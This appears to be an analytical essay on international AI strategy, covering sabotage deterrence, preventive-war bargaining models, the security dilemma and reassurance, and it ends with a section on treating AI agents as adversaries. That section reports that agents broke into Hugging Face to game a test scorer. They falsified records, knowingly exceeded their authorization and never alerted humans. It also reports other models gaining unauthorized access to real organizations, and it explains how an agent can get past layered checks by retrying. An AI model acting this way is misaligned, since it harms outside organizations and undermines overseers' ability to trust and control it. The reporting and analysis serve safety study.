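Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share many of these doubts but don't reject deterrence. They say they cannot tell whether it is more dangerous than a race to build superintelligence, which would also increase the risk of nuclear war. Deterrence could at least provide time to make AI systems safer and to negotiate. They think deterrence deserves the most attention if strong evidence emerges that a catastrophe or a rival's decisive advantage is close.

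They explain the value of restraint with a simple game between two countries. The numbers show only which outcomes each country prefers.

| Outcome for one country | Payoff as advocates of racing see it | Payoff as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum see it |
|---|---|---|
| It races alone | 4 | 3 |
| Neither country races | 3 | 5 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back while the other races | 0 | 0 |

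With the first set of payoffs, each country does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and both end up worse off than if neither had. This is the well-known prisoner's dilemma. The second set reflects the dangers of a race, doubts about a decisive advantage and the benefits of cooperation. Here a country should race only if it expects the other to do so. If it thinks the other will race with probability x, holding back is better when

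5 × (1 − x) > 3 × (1 − x) + x, so x must be below two-thirds.

The threshold would change with the numbers, but trust matters whenever the payoffs are ranked in this order. Deterrence can support cooperation by making racing alone less attractive. It can also undermine cooperation, because a country that finds foreign malware in its data centres will become more suspicious of the country that put it there.

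Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add two conditions. The leaders of both countries must already believe in MAIM, since a government that regards superintelligence as science fiction won't expect anyone to attack over it. Cyberattacks must also remain effective. If AI systems become very good at finding and fixing software weaknesses, covert sabotage may stop working, leaving missiles as the only threat. They also say a long standoff might lead governments to build AI systems designed to defeat human adversaries, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. They leave open how much worse this would be than what governments would do anyway.

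### How far MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM is a deliberate reference to mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. Wildeford and Delaney list the features that made MAD work and find that MAIM has few of them.

| Nuclear deterrence | Problem for MAIM | Reply by Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A missile launch is an unmistakable red line | AI progress is gradual | A recursion is a usable line, and lines can be ambiguous |
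| Early-warning systems can see an attack coming | States may hide projects or misjudge what they can do | Large data centres are hard to hide underground, and verification can help |
| The victim knows who attacked | Attackers can disguise cyber operations | Sabotage can deter without proof of who did it |
| Retaliation is almost certain to succeed | Sabotage may fail or cause only a delay | MAIM does not depend on retaliation |
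| Warheads do not launch themselves | An AI system may escape control | This gives states another reason to stop a rival's project |
| Both sides understand the situation | Few governments think in these terms | Views will change, since MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930 |

Hendrycks and Khoja say that the comparison was only a teaching aid and that critics should not judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. That is fair, and it means several rows in the table do not count against MAIM. It also means that the record of nuclear deterrence offers little support for MAIM, which would have to succeed for different reasons.

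MAD and MAIM differ most in what each threat is meant to prevent. In the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union let each other build thousands of warheads and threatened to retaliate only if the other side used them. Under MAIM, the threat is meant to prevent a rival from building superintelligence, which doesn't exist yet and may never exist. As Mazarr puts it, this inverts the logic of MAD. Each nuclear power could wait to see whether an alarm was false because its forces could survive a first strike, but under MAIM a state that waits may lose its chance to act.

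A closer nuclear comparison is the effort to stop new countries from getting the bomb. In a footnote, Wildeford and Delaney point out that for countries other than the recognized nuclear powers, building the weapon is itself the red line. Hendrycks and Khoja likewise compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. But the United States is much stronger than Iran, and Iran has no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. MAIM would apply the same kind of pressure between two nuclear powers, each with a large AI industry that it regards as legitimate.

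Hendrycks and Khoja call MAIM "preemption", a term that strategists usually reserve for answering an attack that seems imminent. Sabotaging an unfinished AI system is preventive unless the bid for superintelligence itself counts as an attack, as Hendrycks and Khoja claim it does. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr had called threats of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this describes the bid for total dominance, which other states may resist in self-defence. Their answer is persuasive if a state really is seeking dominance, but much less so if the state says it wants to cure diseases and its rivals have a 30% chance of being right that it seeks dominance.

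MAIM is also partly compellence. Demanding that nobody start a recursion is deterrence if nobody has started one, but demanding that companies stop projects already under way is compellence. Compellence is difficult here because a government would have to publicly shut down a prestigious industry at a foreign power's demand. As AI systems take over more AI research, the same demand gradually changes from deterrence into compellence. This is a reason to agree on red lines early. It also supports the proposal to draw them at chips or data centres, but only if the threshold is set above the scale any country has already reached.

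### Deterrence by denial through resilience

States can use denial in the opposite way, by protecting themselves so well that a rival gains little from attacking. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend this for the United States in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. In nuclear strategy, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond, so that no one has to fire on a warning that may be false. They want the American AI industry to be resilient enough to survive interference, and the armed forces to be able to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the race to AGI takes, and to keep as many choices as possible open for later, rather than to win the race or slow it.

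Mazarr proposes a similar approach, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium. He would have the United States disperse, conceal and defend parts of its AI infrastructure, keep spare capacity, and invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind. He would also prepare the rest of society, for example by protecting power grids and training people to keep working when systems fail. These preparations overlap with Jackson's fallbacks for AI accidents. But Mazarr would also have the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. He accepts that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough by themselves, and regards them as a basis for further agreements.

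This kind of denial is less demanding than MAIM because a country that strengthens its own defences doesn't have to identify when a rival's project becomes dangerous, and a false alarm does it little harm. The defences are also useful against criminals and terrorists. If Mazarr is right that advantages from AI will arrive gradually and unevenly, a resilient country would have time to adapt to each one.

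Supporters of MAIM want data centres to stay exposed, while Mazarr wants them protected. The nuclear precedent can support either side. Cold War strategists thought that protecting the missiles needed for retaliation was stabilizing, because it removed the temptation to strike first. But many of them thought that protecting cities with missile defences was destabilizing, because a country with protected cities might feel free to attack. A data centre that runs a country's defences resembles the protected missiles, while one training a system to overcome a rival's nuclear forces is more like the missile defences. The same data centre could do both, and a foreign government might not be able to tell which it was doing.

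Resilience also depends on the assumption that no single advance will be overwhelming. If a recursion produced a decisive advantage within months, dispersed data centres and a well-protected power grid might not save the country that came second, which would already have promised not to interfere. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a secretive and heavily protected race would invite panic. A country that hid its data centres to make them resilient could add to that panic unless it also let rivals verify something about what was inside.

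Resilience also does not keep anyone from building a system that escapes control. Frelinger and Mueller deliberately avoid trying to slow development, and a promise of non-interference would protect a reckless project as well as a careful one. Mazarr's strategy includes efforts to make AI systems controllable, but as part of each country's own preparations. Barnett and Scher consider loss of control the most likely result of building superintelligence soon. They think this danger would be lower in a world of mutual sabotage threats than in a largely unregulated one, because development would be slower, but they rate the risk of war in such a world as high. A government that worries mainly about losing control of AI may therefore accept a sabotage policy that one worried mainly about war with China would consider reckless.

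## Preventive attack and the security dilemma

A government that bombs a rival's data centres to keep it from building superintelligence has started a preventive war. Such wars are hard to explain if leaders are rational. Fighting destroys lives and wealth, so some settlement should leave both sides better off than war would. The political scientist James Fearon explained in 1995 why states sometimes fail to reach one, and Robert Powell developed the argument in 2006. Their account, the bargaining model of war, makes it possible to calculate how confident a government would have to be that a rival would build AGI before an attack made sense.

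### Why states fight when both would prefer a deal

Suppose a good, such as a disputed territory, yields 1 a year for ten years, and two states split the yield evenly. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the whole ten-year yield, and the war reduces each state's total by 1.

value of war to each state: 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4

Peace gives each state 5. Both prefer peace to war under any division that gives each more than 4 of the 10, so an acceptable deal gives either state between 4 and 6. The width of this range, 2, is the total that the two states would lose by fighting. A more destructive war widens the range because both sides will accept worse terms to avoid fighting.

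Fearon showed how rational leaders might still fail to reach any of these deals. One reason is private information. Suppose a state has a secret cyberweapon and puts its chance of winning at 0.7, while its rival, unaware of the weapon, puts its own chance at 0.6. The state with the weapon won't accept less than 6 and the rival won't accept less than 5, but there is only 10 to divide. Revealing the weapon would make the rival less demanding, but it would also show the rival which software to repair. If the state claimed to have a weapon without proving it, the rival would have little reason to believe it, because a state without one could make the same claim.

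The other main reason is a commitment problem. A rising state can offer generous terms today, but it cannot bind itself to keep them once it is strong enough to demand better. Its declining rival may prefer to fight while it still has a fair chance. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, credit Powell with the standard example of how a shift in power can cause war even when each side knows everything about the other.

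Fearon also considered indivisible goods, but he thought they seldom explain wars, since states can usually compensate each other in some other way. A state that built a superintelligence could offer others a share of its benefits, even if supremacy through AI seems indivisible. The difficulty would be convincing them that the sharing would continue, which is again a commitment problem.

### What a belief in AGI does to the bargain

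Now suppose the rival may be about to build AGI. If it does, the declining state's chance of winning a war will fall from 0.5 to 0.1 next year. The declining state assigns this shift probability q. To avert an attack, the rival can hand over the whole good this year, but it cannot make a binding promise about the following nine years.

If the shift doesn't happen, the two states keep splitting the good evenly, and the declining state gets another 4.5. If it does, a war would be worth 0.1 × 9 − 1 = −0.1 to the declining state, so that state would give up its whole share rather than fight.

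value of waiting: 1 + 4.5 × (1 − q) = 5.5 − 4.5q

War now is worth 4, so an attack pays if q is above one-third.

If the declining state is certain that the shift will happen, it values waiting at only 1. Its rival could remove the reason for war by also giving it a third of the good in each of the nine later years, raising its total to 4. The rival would keep 6, more than the 4 it can expect from a war now. But the declining state knows in advance that once the rival has AGI, nothing will force it to keep sharing the good.

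The threshold depends heavily on the cost of war and on what the declining state expects to lose. In the table's last column, this state also expects a rival with AGI to destroy it as a state, whether or not it resists, and counts this as a further loss of 10.

| Cost of war to each side | Attack pays if the rival would take the good | Attack pays if the rival would also destroy the state |
|---|---|---|
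| 1 | q above 33% | q above 10% |
| 3 | q above 78% | q above 24% |
| 5 | Never | q above 38% |

The declining state's leaders act on q even if it is inaccurate. Suppose the real chance of the shift is 10% but they think it is 40%. With a war cost of 1, they value waiting at 3.7 and attack, although waiting is actually worth 5.05. This can happen even if AGI never arrives and neither state wanted to conquer the other. A company that exaggerates its progress to attract investors could unintentionally raise q among a foreign state's leaders.

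A slower shift would be less dangerous. Suppose the declining state is certain to lose ground, but its chance of winning will fall only to 0.45 next year. A war next year would still be worth 3.05 to it, so the rival would have to offer at least that much to prevent one. Waiting would be worth at least 4.05, so the state would wait. If AI gives military advantages gradually, as Mazarr expects, the commitment problem may never become severe enough to cause a war.

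The example also favours the attacker by assuming that a war settles the dispute permanently. A strike on data centres might only delay the shift. If the strike costs 1 and delays the shift by two years, the declining state keeps its half share for those two years, which is worth 1. The strike therefore breaks even for a state that is certain AGI is coming and has received no concession, and it is a net loss for a state with any doubt.

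### How likely analysts think preventive war is

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, consider three ways in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. They conclude that the probability of such a war is low, and that a state is more likely to go to war to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one.

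The worked example suggests a reason for this second conclusion. A state that already has AGI would win a war with probability 0.9, so with a cost of 1, an attack is worth 8 to it. If its rival never catches up, it can take all 10 without fighting. If the rival catches up next year, it gets 5.5. It should attack if it thinks the rival has more than a 44% chance of catching up. This threshold is higher than the declining state's 33%, but the belief is much easier to hold. A state that is behind has to guess whether AGI is possible and what it would do, while a state that has AGI knows that it works and that a rival a few months behind will probably build it too.

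History supports the low absolute estimate, at least between nuclear powers. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but never attacked the Soviet Union to protect it. In the early 1960s, American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme and decided against it. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, but neither country could retaliate with nuclear weapons. An attack on a nuclear power's data centres would be much more dangerous for the attacker.

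*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) contains five essays on these dangers, written for RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. In one, as the editors summarize it, Fearon argues that AGI will not end the mutual vulnerability of nuclear powers, because it will provide neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defence. No state could test such a complex operation under real conditions, and its rival could use decoys, move its weapons at random or find other ways to deliver warheads. Even a state with an enormous economic and conventional military lead could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Fearon worries more that AGI will give small groups weapons of mass destruction and the means to subvert whole societies.

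If Fearon is right, the table's last column describes a danger that nuclear powers don't face, and a war between them would cost far more than 5. No belief about AGI would then justify an attack. But leaders who don't accept his argument may still fear that danger. In the same collection, Karl Mueller distinguishes what a technology can do from what leaders believe it can do, and he expects stability to depend on their beliefs. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, likewise warns that a state might feel compelled to strike if it thought a rival was close to neutralizing its nuclear deterrent. Patell and Guest add that such a state might accept the risk of nuclear war to survive.

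Sarah Kreps thinks the greatest danger comes from a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. She suggests that a faster and more transparent race might be safer, because states would come to a shared understanding of the risks sooner. Brundage objects that speed is the problem, since competitors already neglect safety and security to stay ahead. The bargaining model also implies that a transparent race would be safer if it were slow. Transparency helps with the problem of private information, but speed makes the commitment problem worse, because a sudden shift in power is harder to offset with concessions.

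### The CNAS report and its headlines

In August 2026 the possibility of attacking a rival's AI project became news. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) is a report by Jacob Stokes, a former Obama administration official who now works at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Stokes asks what the United States and China would do if AGI were imminent or already existed. He doesn't judge whether or when it will arrive.

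Stokes finds that AGI is becoming a higher priority for Beijing but is not, and might never become, the central goal of China's AI community. He also denies that the first country to build AGI would automatically dominate the other, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth, power and influence at a reasonable cost. In the model's terms, he doubts that AGI would necessarily cause the fall from 0.5 to 0.1.

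The report's nine recommendations include opening diplomatic channels on AI with China, tracking the inputs to AGI, and preparing to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China gets it first. Another calls for a scenario exercise on "when and how" Washington might step in to keep China from building AGI. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith 2025) describes tabletop exercises of this sort at RAND, in which someone playing the National Security Advisor leads participants through the implications of an imagined crisis.

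At an online event on 3 September, Stokes said that agencies including the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence they would need to justify extreme measures, which in his account range from espionage to strikes on data centres. Preparing the evidence for a strike is a larger step than imagining one, but it could still lead to restraint if the agencies found that they could never obtain good enough evidence.

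The headlines went further still. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, kept the word "consider". TechRadar's title, *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, is worded as an instruction, although the article quotes Stokes calling missiles and bombs the "most dangerous" option, with the greatest risk of escalation. TechRadar also wrote that the report suggests AGI is inevitable, but Stokes had only assumed its arrival for the sake of argument. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident database, *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers*, described the strikes as a recommendation.

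Stokes does discuss strikes on data centres, including preventive ones, and an exercise about "when and how" to intervene leaves out the question of whether to intervene at all. William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight, a Washington nonprofit, answered that striking data centres over how China might one day use them would be "the height of recklessness". Data centres are a plausible target. Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centres in March 2026, according to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas*, although Iran was already at war with the United States.

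In China, *Global Times*' *Military strikes on China's data centers?* treated the report as advocacy and called talk of using force against civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism". The newspaper, which belongs to the Communist Party's *People's Daily* group, feared that the ideas could become policy because CNAS was founded by people who later served in government. It also quoted Stokes saying that policymakers could "work backwards from the science to the policy implications", and took this as an admission that he had wanted to influence policy from the start. Stokes had been comparing AGI with nuclear weapons, whose physics policymakers had to understand before they could decide what to do about them. A Chinese official who read only the *Global Times* would have concluded that well-connected Americans were planning an attack.

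### The security dilemma in an AI race

A military exercise that Washington considers prudent can make Beijing feel less safe. Robert Jervis gave the standard account of this problem, the security dilemma, in 1978. No world government protects states, so each has to provide for its own safety, and many ways of doing so threaten others. Those others respond in kind, and both sides can end up less secure, even though neither wanted more than safety.

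Jervis argued that the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attack is easier than defence and whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. If attack is easier, each state has reason to strike first in a crisis, and a small advantage in weapons matters a great deal. A state that builds fixed fortifications along its border protects itself without frightening its neighbour, but a state that builds tanks may intend either to defend or to invade. The dilemma is worst when attack is easier and states cannot infer each other's plans from their weapons.

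AI does badly on the second count. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in their essay for the RAND and Perry World House collection, point out that military and civilian AI are often functionally identical. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to see a country's military and economic secrets. Knowing who owns a system doesn't help much either. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers repeatedly linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private company, to American state power after its AlphaGo system mastered the board game Go. An American firm that builds a better model to win customers can alarm Beijing even if the US government has no part in the project.

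It is less clear whether AI favours attack or defence. A system that finds software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, and the balance depends on who acts first. But leaders who expect superintelligence to give a decisive advantage believe, in effect, that attack will soon overwhelm defence, and this belief worsens the security dilemma even if it is false.

Vaynman and Volpe propose to make military AI distinguishable instead of limiting AI itself. Leading states and companies would form a cartel with common standards, such as verifiable watermarks or separate hardware for military systems. Companies would have commercial reasons to join, because governments might pay more for compliant products and exclude other firms from their markets. The proposal directly addresses the distinguishability half of Jervis's problem, but it would do less about a civilian system so capable that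 its owner could turn it to military use within days.

The dilemma also assumes that both states mainly want safety. If one is determined to dominate, the other's fears are correct, and reassurance from the stronger side would be deceptive. Stokes's evidence that China's approach to AGI is mixed and unsettled gives some support to the more hopeful view that China mainly wants safety, but his recommendations show how hard it is to act on that view. He wants the United States to open a channel to China while denying it American technology and preparing to steal its AGI. Each measure has a defensive purpose, but a Chinese planner who saw the whole list would have good reason to prepare for the worst.

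### How the payoffs decide the result

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest model of an AI race. Suppose each of two countries gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 1. Each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 2 instead of 3.

Suppose that racing also creates a risk of catastrophe for both countries. Each country's expected loss from this risk is 1.5 if one country races and 2 if both do.

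| Outcome | Payoffs without the catastrophe | Payoffs with it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 each | 3 each |
| One country races | 4 for the racer, 1 for the other | 2.5 for the racer, −0.5 for the other |
| Both countries race | 2 each | 0 each |

Each country should now make the same choice it expects the other to make, because holding back is better if the other holds back (3 rather than 2.5) and racing is still better if the other races (0 rather than −0.5). Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both equilibria, meaning neither country can do better by changing its choice alone. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the other is less than 50% likely to race.

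A small change in the assumed probability of catastrophe can reverse the policy advice. Suppose a catastrophe would reduce each country's payoff by 30. If one country's racing makes it 5% likely, the expected loss is 1.5, as in the table. If racing makes it only 3% likely, the expected loss is 0.9, racing alone yields 3.1, and restraint is no longer an equilibrium. Two advisers who agree about everything else could recommend opposite policies because one estimates 3% and the other 5%, and no existing evidence can settle which is right.

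Whether a country joins a race also depends on how much danger the second racer adds. In the table, a country that joins gains 1 in competitive terms and adds only 0.5 to its expected loss from catastrophe, so it joins. If joining added more than 1, each country would do better to hold back whatever the other did. The added danger might be that large if catastrophe came mainly from rivals neglecting safety under pressure. If a single reckless project is enough to endanger everyone, the second racer adds little danger, and fear of catastrophe gives it little reason to stay out.

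Concern about AI safety in Washington alone would not end a race with Beijing, because both governments have to believe in the danger. If only one does, the other races regardless, and the worried government's best reply is to race as well.

RAND researchers have published two formal models of this kind. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two identical countries that each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that gives less priority to reducing risk. Exactly one country builds AGI, and the other adopts it later and benefits less. Both tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risks of acceleration. If the perceived risks are larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable.

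This matches the two halves of the table. Abraham and colleagues describe their model as mathematically neutral, and the model helps separate dangers that come from the technology from those that better coordination could remove. But it assumes that one country is certain to build AGI, so it cannot show whether both should refrain. It also assumes that the countries have the same information and perceive the same risks, which leaves out the case in which only one of them is worried. Abraham and colleagues conclude that incentives will favour acceleration until coordination rests on common knowledge of the global risks.

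Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also starts from a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China but reaches a more pessimistic result. Cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, yet in a single round the two countries sabotage each other. Root then adds repeated rounds, possible pre-emptive strikes and "wonder weapons" that come with AGI, and each addition makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation on nonproliferation becomes possible only when the model includes risks that accumulate for both countries, such as misuse and misalignment.

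Repeated play supports cooperation in many games because a player who cheats today can expect punishment tomorrow. AGI may be different if a country expects to win so completely that nobody can punish it later. If AI cannot give a country such an advantage, repetition should help cooperation more than it does in Root's model.

The two RAND models have different starting points, but in both, cooperation depends on shared danger. Neither can measure how large that danger is. They are most useful for identifying which beliefs about AI a recommendation depends on.

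### Reassuring a rival

If fear of a future shift in power can cause an attack, the state that expects to become stronger benefits from reducing that fear. Mueller lists three ways to avert attacks on AGI projects. A state can protect its facilities so that attacks are likely to fail, threaten to retaliate, or reassure and reward its rivals, for example with transparency or shared technology. It is hard to credibly threaten retaliation for a covert attack that nobody can trace. Protection can look like preparation for a dash to AGI. Reassurance avoids both problems, but it works only if the rival believes it.

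Patell and Guest examine a strategy of restraint, in which the United States would convince its adversaries that it would not "trample" them even if it became able to. Trampling, their term for the worst outcome for other countries, means using AI to threaten a rival state's survival. They argue that restraint would also serve American interests, because a preventive war would be terrible for Americans even if they won. During the Cold War, the United States sometimes designed its nuclear forces for stability at the expense of its ability to win.

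A government's assurances are weak evidence that it is peaceful, since an aggressive government would offer the same ones. Political scientists therefore look for costly signals, which are actions that an aggressive government would lose too much by imitating. One kind, known as tying hands, exposes a government to penalties later if it breaks a promise. For example, an American president could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and allies would hold the government to account if it broke its word.

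AGI creates what Patell and Guest call the power-shift problem. The penalty for breaking a promise has to outweigh the gains from breaking it after the balance of power has changed. In the worked example, a rival that promises a third of the good for nine years can save 3 by defaulting, so deterring default would require a loss of more than 3 in reputation or other penalties. A real decisive advantage would be worth far more. Other countries might no longer be able to impose any penalty, and American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Even a large sum held as a guarantee could become trivial if AI made its owner much richer.

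Models of signalling usually give each state a fixed "type", such as peaceful or aggressive, which a costly signal can reveal. The type-shift problem is that intentions can change. Presidents leave office, and officials who sincerely reject domination today may change their minds when it becomes easy. No American official has held that much power, so adversaries have little evidence about how any of them would behave and may assume the worst.

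Some of the proposed measures, which Patell and Guest call foreclosure guarantees, try to remove the option of trampling instead of penalizing it. Their suggestions include writing respect for sovereignty into model specifications (the documents that describe how an AI system should behave), using hardware to keep AI systems from having certain capabilities, and changing the rules on who can authorize war. In principle, foreclosure is the better answer to the power-shift problem, because a state cannot be tempted by something it is unable to do. In practice, a government can rewrite a specification or build new hardware, so a rival would need some assurance that these changes would be slow or easy to detect.

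Complete reassurance may not be necessary. Patell and Guest point out that an adversary may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is on course to get one, or that it would use one to trample others. If Chinese leaders put these probabilities at 70%, 80% and 80%, each assuming the one before, they would see about a 45% chance of all three.

q = 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = about 45%

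In the example with a war cost of 1, this value of q is high enough to make attacking the better choice. If reassurance lowers only the last figure to 50%, q falls to 28% and waiting becomes better, even though Chinese leaders would still think the United States was as likely as not to trample them if it could. If they expect any American advantage to be temporary, the assurances also need to last only until China catches up.

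Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks, according to CNAS. Some Chinese specialists support such talks. A text published by Tsinghua CISS, an international security research centre at Tsinghua University, argues that AI safety belongs on the agenda of high-level meetings because no country can manage cross-border risks alone. At the CNAS event in early September, Stokes said the best case for the leaders' next meeting was that both sides would find it constructive.

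After that meeting, on 25 September, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. The United States said both sides had agreed to the name. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The difference may be only diplomatic wording, but one would also expect it if the American government were more preoccupied with superintelligence than the Chinese one.

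An incident channel deals mainly with the information problem. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, as such agents broke into other organizations in 2026, Beijing could mistake the accident for an attack. A quick explanation might prevent retaliation, and it would be more convincing if the Americans also handed over the agent's records, since an attacker would not want to reveal its methods.

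The commitment problem is harder to discuss, because neither government can guarantee how its successors will act, or how it will act itself once it has AGI. At the next exchange, due by November, the diplomats could start with measures that either side can check now, such as notice of very large training runs. These measures would give the trailing country less reason to rely on its worst guess about q, although they would not prove that the leading country would show restraint later.

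## Treating an AI system as an adversary

If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese power company, the US government would call it an accident, meaning that no person had intended it. That would leave open whether the agent had intended it. If AI agents can have intent, they can be threats rather than hazards, and people could try to deter them or bargain with them, as they would with a hostile state. Otherwise, the agent is a faulty product that the company's engineers have to repair.

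### What intent could mean

In the strongest sense, intent is a goal that a system keeps pursuing in different settings and by different means. It can also mean a tendency to act in a certain way across many situations, whether or not there is an aim behind it. Apparent intent may also be a habit that training rewards happened to produce. For example, a model rewarded for passing software tests may have learned to tamper with them, and may keep doing so where it gains nothing.

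These meanings overlap, because training shapes everything an AI model does, including any stable goals it has. Human ambitions have causes too, and people who hold them can still be adversaries. Tracing a behaviour to training therefore doesn't show that the system is harmless or that it isn't an adversary. A strategist mainly needs to know whether the system finds new means to the same end when people obstruct it.

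| Meaning of intent | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Stable goal | The system pursues the same end in unrelated tasks, gives up rewards for it and finds new means when blocked | The behaviour stops when the assigned task changes |
| Tendency | Similar behaviour occurs in many differently designed tests | The behaviour occurs in only one kind of test |
| By-product of training | The behaviour first appears after particular training runs, and correcting the rewards removes it | The behaviour survives retraining or returns in new forms |

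METR has called for independent investigations after an incident to collect this kind of evidence. The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators to ask whether an agent would have done something more severe in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fix would address the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

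### Why an adversary needs different defences

Suppose a company puts two checks between its agents and the internet, and each misses one harmful action in ten. If the harmful actions are random errors and the checks fail independently, about one in a hundred gets past both. But an agent looking for a way out can keep trying. With a 1% chance each time, it has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in a hundred attempts, and a better chance if it learns from its failures.

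A faulty machine, like an adversary, can repeat an action thousands of times, so a limit on attempts is useful against both. Other precautions make sense mainly against an adversary. Engineers dealing with an ordinary fault can let the system know how the checks work, ask it to report on its own conduct, and use a second copy of it as a monitor, but each of these could help an adversary.

Training a model to stop an observed fault usually reduces the fault, but if the model has a stable goal that conflicts with its engineers' goals, the same training may teach it to avoid only the behaviour they can see. Treating every fault as hostile also causes problems, because secrecy about tests and failures makes it harder for outside engineers to find the cause.

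### The break-in at Hugging Face

The most detailed evidence about an AI agent's apparent motives comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) presents this evidence. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. To say that an agent "believed" something here means only that its reasoning contained the claim.

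OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. Their hacking tasks came from a test called ExploitGym, in which an estimated 30–40% of the target programs cannot be exploited in the required way. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked.

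An AI classifier examined 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as wanting to help other agents. It classified the scorer as the main motive for about 60% and solutions or records as the main motive for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

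Much of this looks like the work of an adversary. The agents divided the labour, worked for days and changed their methods when one failed. Their reasoning showed that they knew the attack was out of bounds, and one agent wrote that the user "only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Some gave up their own chance of passing to get information for the others. About 7% of the transcripts contained records that agents had falsified, though only in small experiments. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and none in which one did.

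The same report supports the view that the agents were faulty machines. OpenAI had given many of them impossible tasks by mistake, and one researcher said that their training had taught them to collaborate in certain cases. The agents wrongly believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had cheated. Answers they had already obtained by cheating would have earned full marks, so the attack was unnecessary even for their own purpose. They falsified records to fool the scorer, and their reasoning contained only rare and weak signs of trying to deceive people.

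The evidence fits the idea that the agents kept the goal of passing the test throughout, but it gives much less support to the idea that they had aims of their own beyond it. Pursuing that goal made them adversaries to Hugging Face's security staff, because hundreds of agents were searching for weaknesses at once. The agents also varied in how much restraint they showed. One refused to join because the activity was malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a dataset's owner because it regarded this as manipulating a real person, and the agent that had proposed the plan complied.

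Wijk and colleagues could not determine which kind of intent was involved. Their agreement with OpenAI excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. They also had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, although agents running on that model had taken part in the attack. They noticed no lies in its analysis but could not rule them out, a problem that investigators of an ordinary software fault would not have.

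### Other agents that left their assignments

Later in July, Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), a configuration mistake had left an outside company's testing environment connected to the internet. Anadolu Agency reported that the models were Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and an internal model, and that a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems.

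If the models are viewed as adversaries, the fact that three different ones attacked real organizations when they had the opportunity suggests a common tendency. Viewing them as faulty machines puts the emphasis on the people who told them to attack something and then failed to isolate them from outside systems. Evidence that the models recognized the targets as real and outside the assignment would favour the first interpretation. Without that evidence, the configuration mistake explains most of what happened.

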